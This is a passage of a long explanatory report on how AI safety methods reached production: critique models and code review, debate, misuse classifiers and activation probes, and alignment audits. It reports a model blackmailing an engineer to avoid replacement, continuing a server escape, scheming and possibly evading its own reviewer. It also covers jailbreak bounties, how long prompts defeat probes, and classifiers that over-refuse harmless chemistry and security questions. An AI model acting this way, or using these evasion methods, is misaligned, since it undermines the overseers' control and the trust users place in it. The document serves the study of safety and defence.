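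For comparison, contractors from the group that produced ChatGPT's training data reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about 50 minutes per example. Both CriticGPT and ChatGPT without critique training caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers. On bugs ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues warn that these contractors do not represent the best human reviewers, and that many lacked the specialist knowledge some tasks required.

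CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include invented or trivial ones. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing one by its reward score plus a bonus for length, but they did not know which balance would be best for RLHF. Contractors who edited a critique from CriticGPT wrote more complete reviews than unaided contractors and included fewer invented bugs than the model did alone.

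In another experiment, OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person reviewed the answer using the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Second raters working without critiques found similarly serious problems in only 6% of answers that had been rated flawless. The gap suggests that the critic helps, but it combines two effects: reviewers with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and the critiques may have persuaded some of them to be too harsh.

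CriticGPT was a small addition to RLHF. It started from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights) as the ChatGPT models in the study and took nearly all its examples from the existing pipeline. To help contractors, the researchers filled in the review form with the model's critique beforehand. They thank colleagues in the acknowledgements for the post-training software, the computing infrastructure and the collection of human data, which a team starting from nothing would have had to provide. By a crude extrapolation, they estimated that a larger model without their data would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining to detect bugs as well. The main new expense was several months of contractors' work.

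OpenAI's researchers did not test whether a model trained on ratings made with CriticGPT's help would write better code. That would have meant running the whole of RLHF twice, which they considered too expensive. A product team could therefore see that raters caught more bugs with CriticGPT, but not how much the product would improve.

### From critiques to code review

Maja Trębacz, one of CriticGPT's lead authors, later worked on a code reviewer for OpenAI's own engineers. In most software companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the shared code. The new reviewer is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and comments on pull requests as a colleague would. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT influenced their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment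 in practice". It had worked on short pieces of code, whereas a reviewer has to understand how a change affects the rest of a large program. The Codex reviewer can search the project's whole code repository and run the code to check a suspected problem.

In a talk with the same title, Trębacz explained why her team had chosen code review. Developers already did it and trusted it, so nobody had to persuade them to accept a new safety procedure. But they also had firm expectations of what a useful review looks like, and would ignore one that wasted their time.

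This is why the team favoured precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are right, over recall, the share of real bugs that it finds. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching a bug saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with probability *p* of being right then saves 80*p* − 30 minutes on average, so the reviewer should comment only if it is at least 37.5% sure. If catching a typo saves only 5 minutes, a comment about it wastes 5 minutes overall even when it is right. Engineers who keep receiving comments like that will stop reading the reviewer's comments, including the ones about serious bugs.

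Checks during training can raise more false alarms than a reviewer that developers use, because no engineer has to spend time on them. OpenAI can therefore use an oversensitive checker to catch as many errors as possible. Training-time checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer has to guess what a programmer intended. For these reasons, the team treats the reviewer that developers see as a separate training task, although both come from the same line of research.

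Adoption began with a pilot in Trębacz's team. In September 2025, when OpenAI released the GPT-5-Codex model, Ticong's *OpenAI GPT-5 Codex Update* reported that Codex was reviewing most of the company's pull requests and flagging hundreds of issues a day. By October it was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and by the end of November it reviewed all of OpenAI's own pull requests.

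Engineers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the tool's comments, and over 80% of the reactions people left on comments were positive. Trębacz and colleagues, who built the tool, add that it prevented several critical failures and problems that would have blocked launches, and that fewer changes needed a bug fix afterwards, but they give no figures for this. A code change is decent evidence that an engineer found a comment worth acting on. Reactions are weaker evidence because they are voluntary, and people who found a comment useless may not have left one. Engineers can also be wrong to dismiss a comment. Trębacz said she had several times rejected a comment on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that Codex was right.

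An independent study found a less favourable response to CodeRabbit, a competing product. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) covers 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that developers responded to, across 239 GitHub repositories. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest. These results suggest that developers don't welcome automated review simply because it fits their routine. They don't show that Codex is better, since the two studies counted different things.

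It is unclear whether the reviewer would catch a model that inserted bugs on purpose, one of the dangers that motivated the work, because none of the figures published by Trębacz and colleagues comes from a test with deliberately hidden sabotage. Codex writes much of the code it reviews, so the reviewer may overlook the same faults as the writer, or the writer may learn what the reviewer misses. Developers acted on 46% of its comments on pull requests that Codex had written entirely, compared with 53% for those that people had written. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but concede that they have no clean way to measure whether the model is evading its own checks. A reviewer tuned to comment only when fairly confident would also be more likely to let a carefully disguised fault through.

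They also emphasise the risk that engineers will take a clean review as proof that code is safe. OpenAI recommended Codex as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for a person. That advice is harder to follow as the volume of code grows. In July 2026, OpenAI said that its weekly pull requests had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025 and that review could quickly become the bottleneck. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also cites studies in which most pull requests from coding agents received no review at all.

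OpenAI responded that month by letting each team write its own rules for the reviewer. A team adds them to a file called AGENTS.md in its repository, for instance to forbid code that records personal data. According to AgentPedia (2026), a guide to coding tools, Codex applies the rules to the files a pull request changes and points the programmer to the relevant rule. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026), a blog article about the feature, reports that in OpenAI's own evaluation the reviewer caught 58% of violations of project-specific requirements without the rules and 98% with them.

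The rules recover some of the recall that the team had given up, and they avoid flooding every engineer with comments. They also shift some work to the teams that own the code, who have to write the rules and keep them current. A team can only write rules for mistakes it already knows about, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about unfamiliar bugs.

In April 2026 the same researchers moved from reviewing code to reviewing the actions of coding agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies a coding agent's requests to go beyond its sandbox, the restricted environment it works in, so that the user no longer has to answer each request.

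### Why debate would take more

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate, a more ambitious form of scalable oversight. Two models argue for different answers to a question, a judge who may have much less knowledge than the models decides which was more convincing, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than to expose, so that honest argument would become the winning strategy and people could supervise models whose knowledge exceeds their own.

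CriticGPT's single critique is a distant relative of this, and McAleese and colleagues accept that it may be substantially weaker than a procedure with several rounds. But an ordinary RLHF pipeline lacks much of what training by debate would require:

- Two debaters that learn against each other. In RLHF one model learns against a fixed reward model, which is easier to keep stable.
- Software that runs the debates, with rules about turns, length and evidence.
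- A judge. People cannot read every debate in a training run, so the developer would have to collect human verdicts on many complete debates and train a model to predict them.
- Questions with answers that the researchers know and the judge does not, to check whether the truth is winning or just the better rhetoric.
- A way to turn skill at debating into better answers from the assistant that customers use.

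Debate is therefore a new component. It could also cause new regressions, since a model trained to win arguments may become better at persuading people of false claims. A team could start smaller by having two existing models argue and showing raters the transcript, much as CriticGPT's critiques appeared in a contractor's form. That would test whether debate helps raters before the team built the rest.

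The earlier experiments that McAleese and colleagues cite mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. Debate helped the judges answer more accurately, and more persuasive models led them to the right answer more often. But someone who hasn't read a story can settle a dispute about it by checking a quotation, while there may be no passage that settles a dispute about a large program. Researchers also worry about obfuscated arguments, which are so long and intricate that even an honest opponent can't find the mistake.

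RLHF made debate more practical because both use a reward that a model learns from expensive human judgements, but it did not bring debate as soon as its advocates had hoped. Christiano had expected such methods to start working in interesting ways with much smaller models than they needed, and he says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude.

### Whether RLHF did more harm than good

InstructGPT made models much more useful to paying customers. People who fear that companies are building powerful AI too quickly see this as a reason to regret InstructGPT. By January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, the complaint was common enough that Christiano answered it at length.

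He argued that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' profits, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF anyway as it became important. In his view, developing it earlier let safety researchers start sooner on the problems that RLHF does not solve, and gave them real examples to study. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days.

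Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed strongly. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he blamed ChatGPT for starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that it had drawn about $10 billion in additional investment into AI. Christiano replied that people were reacting to a free, convenient chat interface and to several years of progress they hadn't noticed. He said a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

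About 73% of the time, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a same-sized model trained only by imitation. That is a bigger difference than "nearly as well" suggests, although people who prefer a model's answers in a comparison won't necessarily pay for it. Habryka later pointed to the chatbot Microsoft launched in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. One outside observer guessed that it lacked RLHF. If so, that would suggest imitation was not good enough for a commercial product. Another participant in the discussion thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

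Habryka and Christiano were closer in their estimates than in their rhetoric. Habryka put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Christiano thought that holding back ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was eight to sixteen weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go to companies aiming directly at AGI. He also worried that more competitors would make regulation harder. These are guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and no experiment could settle them.

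They also disagreed about who would have developed RLHF if safety researchers had not. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good. Habryka objected that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have held back if colleagues had argued that RLHF removed an obstacle to commercial success. Habryka would have found an RLHF team at a company with no connection to Christiano's circle more convincing.

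If companies were about to invent RLHF anyway, safety researchers did little harm by developing it first, but they also added little beyond an earlier start. The value of that start depends on how they used it. Christiano concedes that most of the follow-up work did not succeed with models of GPT-3's size, so researchers might have lost little by working on something else until others developed RLHF. He finds this the most compelling argument against the importance of his work.

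Neel Nanda went further than Christiano in his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, claiming that safety work which does not advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work. He reasoned that safety research aims to get models to do what people want, and customers will pay for that. He made an exception for evaluations, which help in a different way, but otherwise questioned the purpose of any technique that could never make a system more useful. He thought the right test was whether work advances safety more than it advances capabilities in general.

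Wiblin objected that a company will pay for commercially useful safety work whether or not safety researchers do it. Nanda answered that it will do so late and in a hurry. When a problem becomes urgent, engineers usually add training data that corrects the behaviour. This often works, but he doesn't expect it to work for deception, since a model might learn to hide its deception better. Safety researchers who start earlier have time to develop other methods and to show that they are realistic.

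Nanda's test is hard to apply in advance. InstructGPT made models more truthful but also more willing to carry out harmful requests, and its effect on the pace of AI development depended on a product that did not exist when the research began. The test is similarly hard to apply to the code reviewer, which catches bugs that AI agents introduce but also makes their code easier to trust, giving OpenAI a reason to let them write more code.

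## Misuse detection at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A code reviewer mostly benefits the same engineers it inconveniences. A system that detects dangerous requests doesn't help the typical user, makes the model more expensive to run and sometimes refuses a harmless question. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both built one anyway. Anthropic started with separate language models, which were effective but expensive, and spent the following year making them cheaper. Google DeepMind started with activation probes, which cost almost nothing to run, and had to make them accurate enough to use.

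### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system in which an input classifier checks the user's prompt and an output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it. Both are language models that Anthropic's researchers fine-tuned to tell harmful text from harmless text. The researchers mainly wanted to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Above all, they wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A novice trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers and couldn't check them, so the researchers worry less about an occasional leak than about a method that works reliably.

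The "constitution" is a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and restricts advice on purifying controlled chemicals. Researchers prompt a model with the list, using one that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, and the model generates questions and answers of both kinds. They create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they add harmless text collected from contractors. To cover a new danger, they can edit the list and generate new data.

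Users expect an answer to appear word by word, so the output classifier has to check the answer as it is generated. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

The first prototype was hard to break but impractical. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody submitted a method that got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

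For the next version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than before. In automated tests, a model blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts with these classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations.

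The 0.38 figure comes from a system that covered only chemical weapons, a narrower scope than that of the system people had attacked. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, it wrongly flagged about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. Refusals also rose more for chemistry questions than for others, so students and chemists with a legitimate interest in the subject were the most likely to be refused by mistake.

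### How a policy got the classifiers deployed

A 23.7% inference overhead is a large burden for teams responsible for a model's speed and price, but Anthropic had already committed to some safeguard of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, which Anthropic has since rewritten, based a model's protections on its capabilities. Sharma and colleagues state that they developed the classifiers as part of the company's commitments under it.

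The policy set a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Models past that threshold needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), including safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under these protections, which included Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic had not established that the model was past the threshold, but Kramár and colleagues quote the company as saying it was "unable to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards".

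Under the policy, anyone who wanted to launch Opus 4 on time needed a safeguard that worked, and the safety researchers had published one, the classifiers, four months earlier. Without the policy, the researchers would have had to persuade product teams to accept a higher running cost for a benefit that customers would never see. The published research mattered as much as the policy, since a requirement that nobody knew how to meet would have led to a delay, a weaker safeguard or pressure to reinterpret the policy. Anthropic wrote the policy and judged its own compliance, so the policy was binding only as long as the company's managers wanted it to be.

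The classifiers probably added less than 23.7% to the compute needed to run Opus 4. That figure comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same classifiers add a smaller percentage to a larger model.

### Reusing the model's own work

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A separate classifier analyses the same text from scratch, without using these activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried building classifiers from the activations instead. One was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results. Another was a copy of the model's last layer, retrained as a classifier.

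They also considered training the main model to do the classification itself, but decided against it because it could damage the model's performance, make the safeguard harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. Shah prefers filters to changes in the weights for much the same reasons.

The better probes detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model. The retrained layer slightly outperformed a classifier 25% of the main model's size. For illustration, the researchers assumed that a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model and the retrained layer 4.25%, because the real figures would have revealed commercial secrets.

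They then used the cheap classifiers to screen requests for an expensive one. The cost of such a system is

*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂,

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first classifier, *C*₂ the cost of the second, and *f* the fraction of harmless requests that the first passes on. If a probe costs 0.1% of the main model's computing, the second classifier costs 100%, and the probe passes on 5% of requests, the total is 0.1% + 5% = 5.1%. That is about a twentieth of what it would cost to run the second classifier on everything. In the experiments, screening cut the cost more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Nobody had yet tested the probes against attackers who were trying to fool them.

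### From 150% to 3.5%

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned these ideas into a system for real traffic. Because an answer can look harmless without the question, they first replaced the original pair of classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This used 50% more compute than the pair.

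They then put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It used about a third as much compute per request, checked all traffic and passed on about 10%. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per request, the two stages use an average of 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, 77% of it in the small classifier. Newer models and more efficient software had cut compute threefold on their own, and with screening added, the system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier.

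The small classifier used most of the remaining compute, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe. The probe uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic, which cuts the total from 0.43 units to about 0.055. This agrees with the eightfold reduction they report.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the original pair | Refusals on live traffic | Serious weaknesses found by paid testers |
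|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The 3.5% is a share of the original classifiers' cost, not the model's. If the original pair added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new system adds about 0.035 × 23.7% = 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's summary figure of about 1%.

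The saving in computing is large, but the other improvements are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but they measured only 0.073% for the original pair themselves, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. Testers found one serious weakness in the final version in 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the version with two separate classifiers, they would have found 1.7, so this is weak evidence that the final version is stronger. The researchers had also changed the test questions and the payments along the way.

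The probe has to give a score at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange, and a harmful exchange often begins innocently. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring that beginning as harmless. To avoid this, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time and gave the averaged score *z* at each position a weight proportional to e^*z*. If one position in an exchange scores −3 and another +2, the second gets more than 99% of the weight between them. The probe can then rate an innocent opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalised heavily.

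The final verdict on a suspicious exchange combines the probe's score and the second classifier's, weighted 55% and 45%. The combination works better than either alone because the two make different mistakes. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, but a high probe score only sends an exchange to the second classifier. A false alarm from the probe therefore usually just uses a little more computing power and briefly delays the user's answer.

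Anthropic measured refusals in a shadow deployment, in which a new system processes real traffic but its verdicts do not affect users. The trial ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. Shadow deployment is a good way to persuade a sceptical product team, because the team can see how many of its users the safeguard would refuse before it refuses any.

### Probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which are hard to separate from harmless requests because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The researchers ran example prompts through Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the activations from a layer halfway through the model.

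The simplest probe they tested gives each token *j* a score *w* · *x*ⱼ, where *x*ⱼ is the list of activations for that token and *w* is a list of learned weights. It averages the scores over the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the average exceeds a threshold.

The probe adds only this multiplication and averaging to work that Gemini does anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe on all 46 layers of a model with 27 billion parameters, with 4,096 activations per layer, needs about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Google DeepMind's probes use a single layer, and Kramár and colleagues estimate that these probes need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation required for a language model to classify the prompt.

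### Why long prompts defeated the first probes

Google DeepMind's researchers trained their probes on short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A user can paste in several complete software projects and ask a question about them.

An averaging probe usually misses a short dangerous request in a very long prompt. Suppose it scores each token in a dangerous passage +5 and every other token −1, and flags a prompt if the average is above 0. A 1,000-token prompt with a 200-token dangerous passage averages (200 × 5 − 800 × 1)/1,000 = +0.2, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt with the same passage, the average falls to almost −1. In the researchers' tests, the averaging probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts and 99% in long ones. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88% of attacks in long prompts,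 because even a very small weight on each harmless token adds up over a million of them.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had met the same weakness and responded by taking the highest value of a moving average. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe they call MultiMax. It has several heads, each a separate scorer with its own learned weights *v*ₕ, and computes

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ),

where *y*ⱼ is a version of token *j*'s activations that a small neural network has processed. Each head keeps only its highest-scoring token. Adding harmless text can't lower a maximum, so the dangerous passage in the example above still scores +5 in a prompt of any length.

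But harmless text can also produce a high maximum, because a million tokens give a million chances for one to score high by accident. MultiMax flagged nearly 8% of the long harmless prompts. The researchers prefer a compromise that takes a weighted average over each run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages, so that a single odd token has less influence.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall weighted error |
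|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Highest 10-token average (preferred) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

An attention probe did slightly better than the preferred design when trained on long prompts, but the researchers avoided this approach because of the work involved. The activations for long prompts did not fit in the memory of even a large cluster of Google's AI chips, so engineers had to build special software to move data in and out. Training also cost 22 times as much as with short prompts.

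Because the prompts were short, the team could save one layer's activations to disk and quickly test new designs on ordinary processors. It also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 designs. AlphaEvolve independently produced a design similar to MultiMax, and its final design had an error of 2.53% without any training on long prompts. Training on long prompts would have taken 22 times the resources per design, so the team could have tried far fewer.

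### Who bears the mistakes

The overall error in the table is a weighted average, and the researchers use the same weights to set a probe's threshold. Errors on ordinary harmless prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and errors on harmless cybersecurity questions 2. Flagging one more percentage point of ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as missing ten more percentage points of attacks.

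Because real attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can make most alarms false. In the tests, the preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If a million short requests included 100 attacks, the probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests, so nearly 99% of its alarms would be false. A product team would want the threshold raised, however dangerous the 91 attacks were.

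Kramár and colleagues originally gave missed attacks a weight of 1. With that weight, the same design flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 16.7% of short attacks. They considered that too many and raised the weight to 5. The choice of weight depends on how bad a company thinks it is to annoy customers compared with letting attackers succeed, which researchers cannot settle by measuring more accurately.

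The low weight on harmless cybersecurity questions means that security professionals are wrongly flagged more often than other users, much as chemists are at Anthropic. The preferred probe flagged 6.7% of short, harmless cybersecurity questions, almost ten times the rate for ordinary prompts. Security professionals are also among the people best placed to prevent the attacks the probe is meant to detect.

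### What the cascade costs

To reduce these errors, the researchers combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash in a cascade with two thresholds. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. Flash classifies only the prompts that score in between.

Kramár and colleagues give two figures for the cascade that do not seem to match. They say that it consults Flash on 8% of inputs, and also that it costs about 1/50 as much as using Flash for everything. If Flash costs 1 unit per input and the probe costs at most 0.0001, then consulting Flash on 8% of inputs costs

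0.0001 + 0.08 × 1 = 0.0801 units,

or about 1/12 of the cost of Flash alone. For the total to be 1/50, or 0.02 units, the cascade could consult Flash on only about 2% of inputs.

The 8% figure is for the setting with the lowest error, whereas the 1/50 is for a cheaper setting that still makes fewer errors than Flash alone. The paper does not give the share of inputs on which the cheaper setting consults Flash, but the calculation implies about 2%. There is a further inconsistency, because in an appendix the lowest-error setting consults Flash on about 3% of inputs, which would put its cost at about 1/33. These calculations assume that the prompts sent to Flash are of average length, since longer prompts cost more to classify.

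Even when it sends 8% of cases to Flash, the cascade costs a twelfth as much as Flash alone. The evidence that it is also more accurate is weaker, because the margins of error overlap for most settings. Using Flash more often than the best setting does makes the results worse, because Flash then overrides correct answers from the probe.

### Two similar designs and the work of installing them

Anthropic and Google DeepMind ended up with nearly the same design, in which a probe checks everything and a language model checks the few cases that look suspicious. Anthropic's probe uses every layer and follows the answer as the model writes it. Google DeepMind's published probes use one layer and check only the prompt, and a high enough score can flag a prompt without a check by the language model. Determined attackers remain a problem for both systems.

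Probes save computing power, but Shah and Farquhar found them complicated to install. A separate classifier needs only the text of the conversation, so engineers can run it beside almost any model, whereas each new model needs a new probe. For the engineers who run the servers, installing a probe is more like adding a new component than making a small addition, at least the first time.

At both companies, the method depended on many engineers whose main contribution was not the research. At Anthropic, Cunningham and colleagues name three core developers of the probe and 14 people who worked on infrastructure for probes and classifiers, with two people in both groups. At Google DeepMind, a separate workstream called Gemini Introspection put probes into production, and Kramár and colleagues, a group of seven, thank 15 members of that workstream by name. Neither list shows how much time anyone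 spent.

Google DeepMind's researchers designed their method to suit those engineers. They tested it on realistic traffic, set thresholds that would rarely affect ordinary users and kept the probe small. They also worked with the people who would install it. Shah and Farquhar also credit a Google policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, with getting staff to start early.

Anthropic's classifiers have the longer public record of use. The company deployed them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and seven months later was testing a successor that uses less compute on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Cunningham and colleagues describe the successor as guarding that model, but their traffic figures come from the shadow deployment, so it may not yet have been blocking requests. Google DeepMind had probes in user-facing versions of Gemini by January 2026, and in July Shah and Farquhar described them as a safeguard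 the company had managed to install. These papers show that the methods reached production or live trials, but both companies have since released newer models, and the papers don't show whether engineers have retrained the probes for the models in use in late 2026.

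## Alignment audits at Anthropic and the tools shared between laboratories

An alignment audit examines a model for signs that it has learned aims or habits its developers did not intend, unlike probes and classifiers, which guard against people who misuse the model. Anthropic staged an experimental audit in early 2025 and within months published an audit alongside a major new model.

### An objective planted by colleagues

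In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, first trained a model on invented documents about the reward models used in RLHF. According to the documents, reward models give high scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these supposed flaws. It also started exploiting others that its training had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned a general aim of producing whatever reward models score highly.

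Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three could inspect its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. They searched the training data, examined the model's internal activations with sparse autoencoders, and prompted the model in unusual ways, for instance by having it write the user's half of a conversation. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and failed to identify the objective.

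Only the fourth team had restricted access, so the experiment can't show how much access matters in general. Planted objectives also leave traces in the training data that accidental ones might not. But outside evaluators often have no more access than the fourth team, so its failure is a reason to doubt their results when they report finding no problems.

### The first published assessment

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from the same spring, proposed making audits a normal part of post-training. Developers would audit a model at several points, using many methods in parallel. If they saw a warning sign, they would look for its cause, then retrain from an earlier version of the model with that cause removed. They would repeat this until the audits found nothing worrying, then keep monitoring after release. The plan depends on developers being able to catch misalignment long before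 they understand it well enough to prevent it.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the report a laboratory publishes on a model's abilities, risks and tests. The *System Card* (2025) was the company's first to contain a detailed alignment assessment, a section of about 30 pages that Anthropic described as a pilot.

Part of the assessment was an automated audit by language models. A researcher writes a short seed instruction, which might ask for a scenario that gives the target (the model under audit) a chance to evade its safeguards. A second model, the auditor, turns the instruction into a test. It writes a system prompt for the target, sends messages as if it were a user and makes up the output of any tools the target tries to use. If the conversation reveals nothing useful, the auditor can rewind it and try a different message. After about 32 turns, a third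 model, the judge, scores the conversation from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions, including deception and self-preservation.

Researchers wrote 207 seed instructions and reused them with each new model, so each further audit mainly required computing power and time to read the results. The scores depend on which scenarios the researchers chose, so they can show that one model behaves worse than another but not how often either misbehaves in ordinary use.

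The assessment as a whole led to several changes in training:

| Finding in early versions | Anthropic's response | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Obeyed system prompts that asked for serious harm, such as planning terrorist attacks | Several rounds of changes, including restoring a dataset that someone had left out by accident | About as cautious as earlier models |
| Sometimes played a deceptive AI that it had read about in Anthropic's published research | A small dataset aimed at the problem | Problem largely gone |
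| Continued an escape from Anthropic's servers once it believed one had begun | Targeted training, added very late | Problem still largely present |

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the card's description of the second repair. As a small addition to Opus 4's training, engineers used prompts from the research paper, paired with answers in the style of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model that the paper had not influenced. The missing dataset was an ordinary mistake in the pipeline, and the people responsible for post-training had their own reasons to want it found.

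Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, also examined an early version and found so much scheming that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic attributed most of the scheming to the excessive obedience that it later reduced. It had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model, and no other outsider confirmed the fix. Anthropic relied on its own automated audit to conclude that the behaviour was now in line with that of other released models.

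The final model also kept some alarming behaviour. In one scenario, it was given information that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair, and it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the only alternative was to accept replacement. The company judged that these concerns did not amount to a major new risk and released Opus 4. Its scaling policy required tests for dangerous capabilities before release, but not an alignment assessment, so the assessment could inform the release decision but not formally block it.

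### What happens when developers train against an audit

Anthropic used a few prompts from the automated audits in reinforcement learning, to correct behaviour the audits had found. Training on test material can teach a model to pass the test without fixing the underlying problem. Anthropic thought this effect was small because it had used few prompts and the auditor changes its approach when the target model refuses. It also added new instructions that approached the same behaviour from other angles.

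The same danger exists even if no test prompt enters training. Each time developers reject a model that fails and train another, they make it more likely that the one they finally accept passed by luck. Suppose every attempt produces a dangerous model, and each of *k* independent audit methods misses it with probability *m*. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets past every method is

1 − (1 − *m*^*k*)^*n*.

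If each method misses 20% of dangerous models, the chance that a dangerous model gets past two methods within five attempts is about 18%. With six methods, the chance is only about 6% even after a thousand attempts. Anthropic's essay makes a similar point without the arithmetic, saying that thousands of repetitions might be safe with many excellent methods, while a handful could be too many with two or three. These figures depend heavily on the methods failing independently, and a model that can recognise tests may defeat all six for the same reason.

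### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pragmatic interpretability

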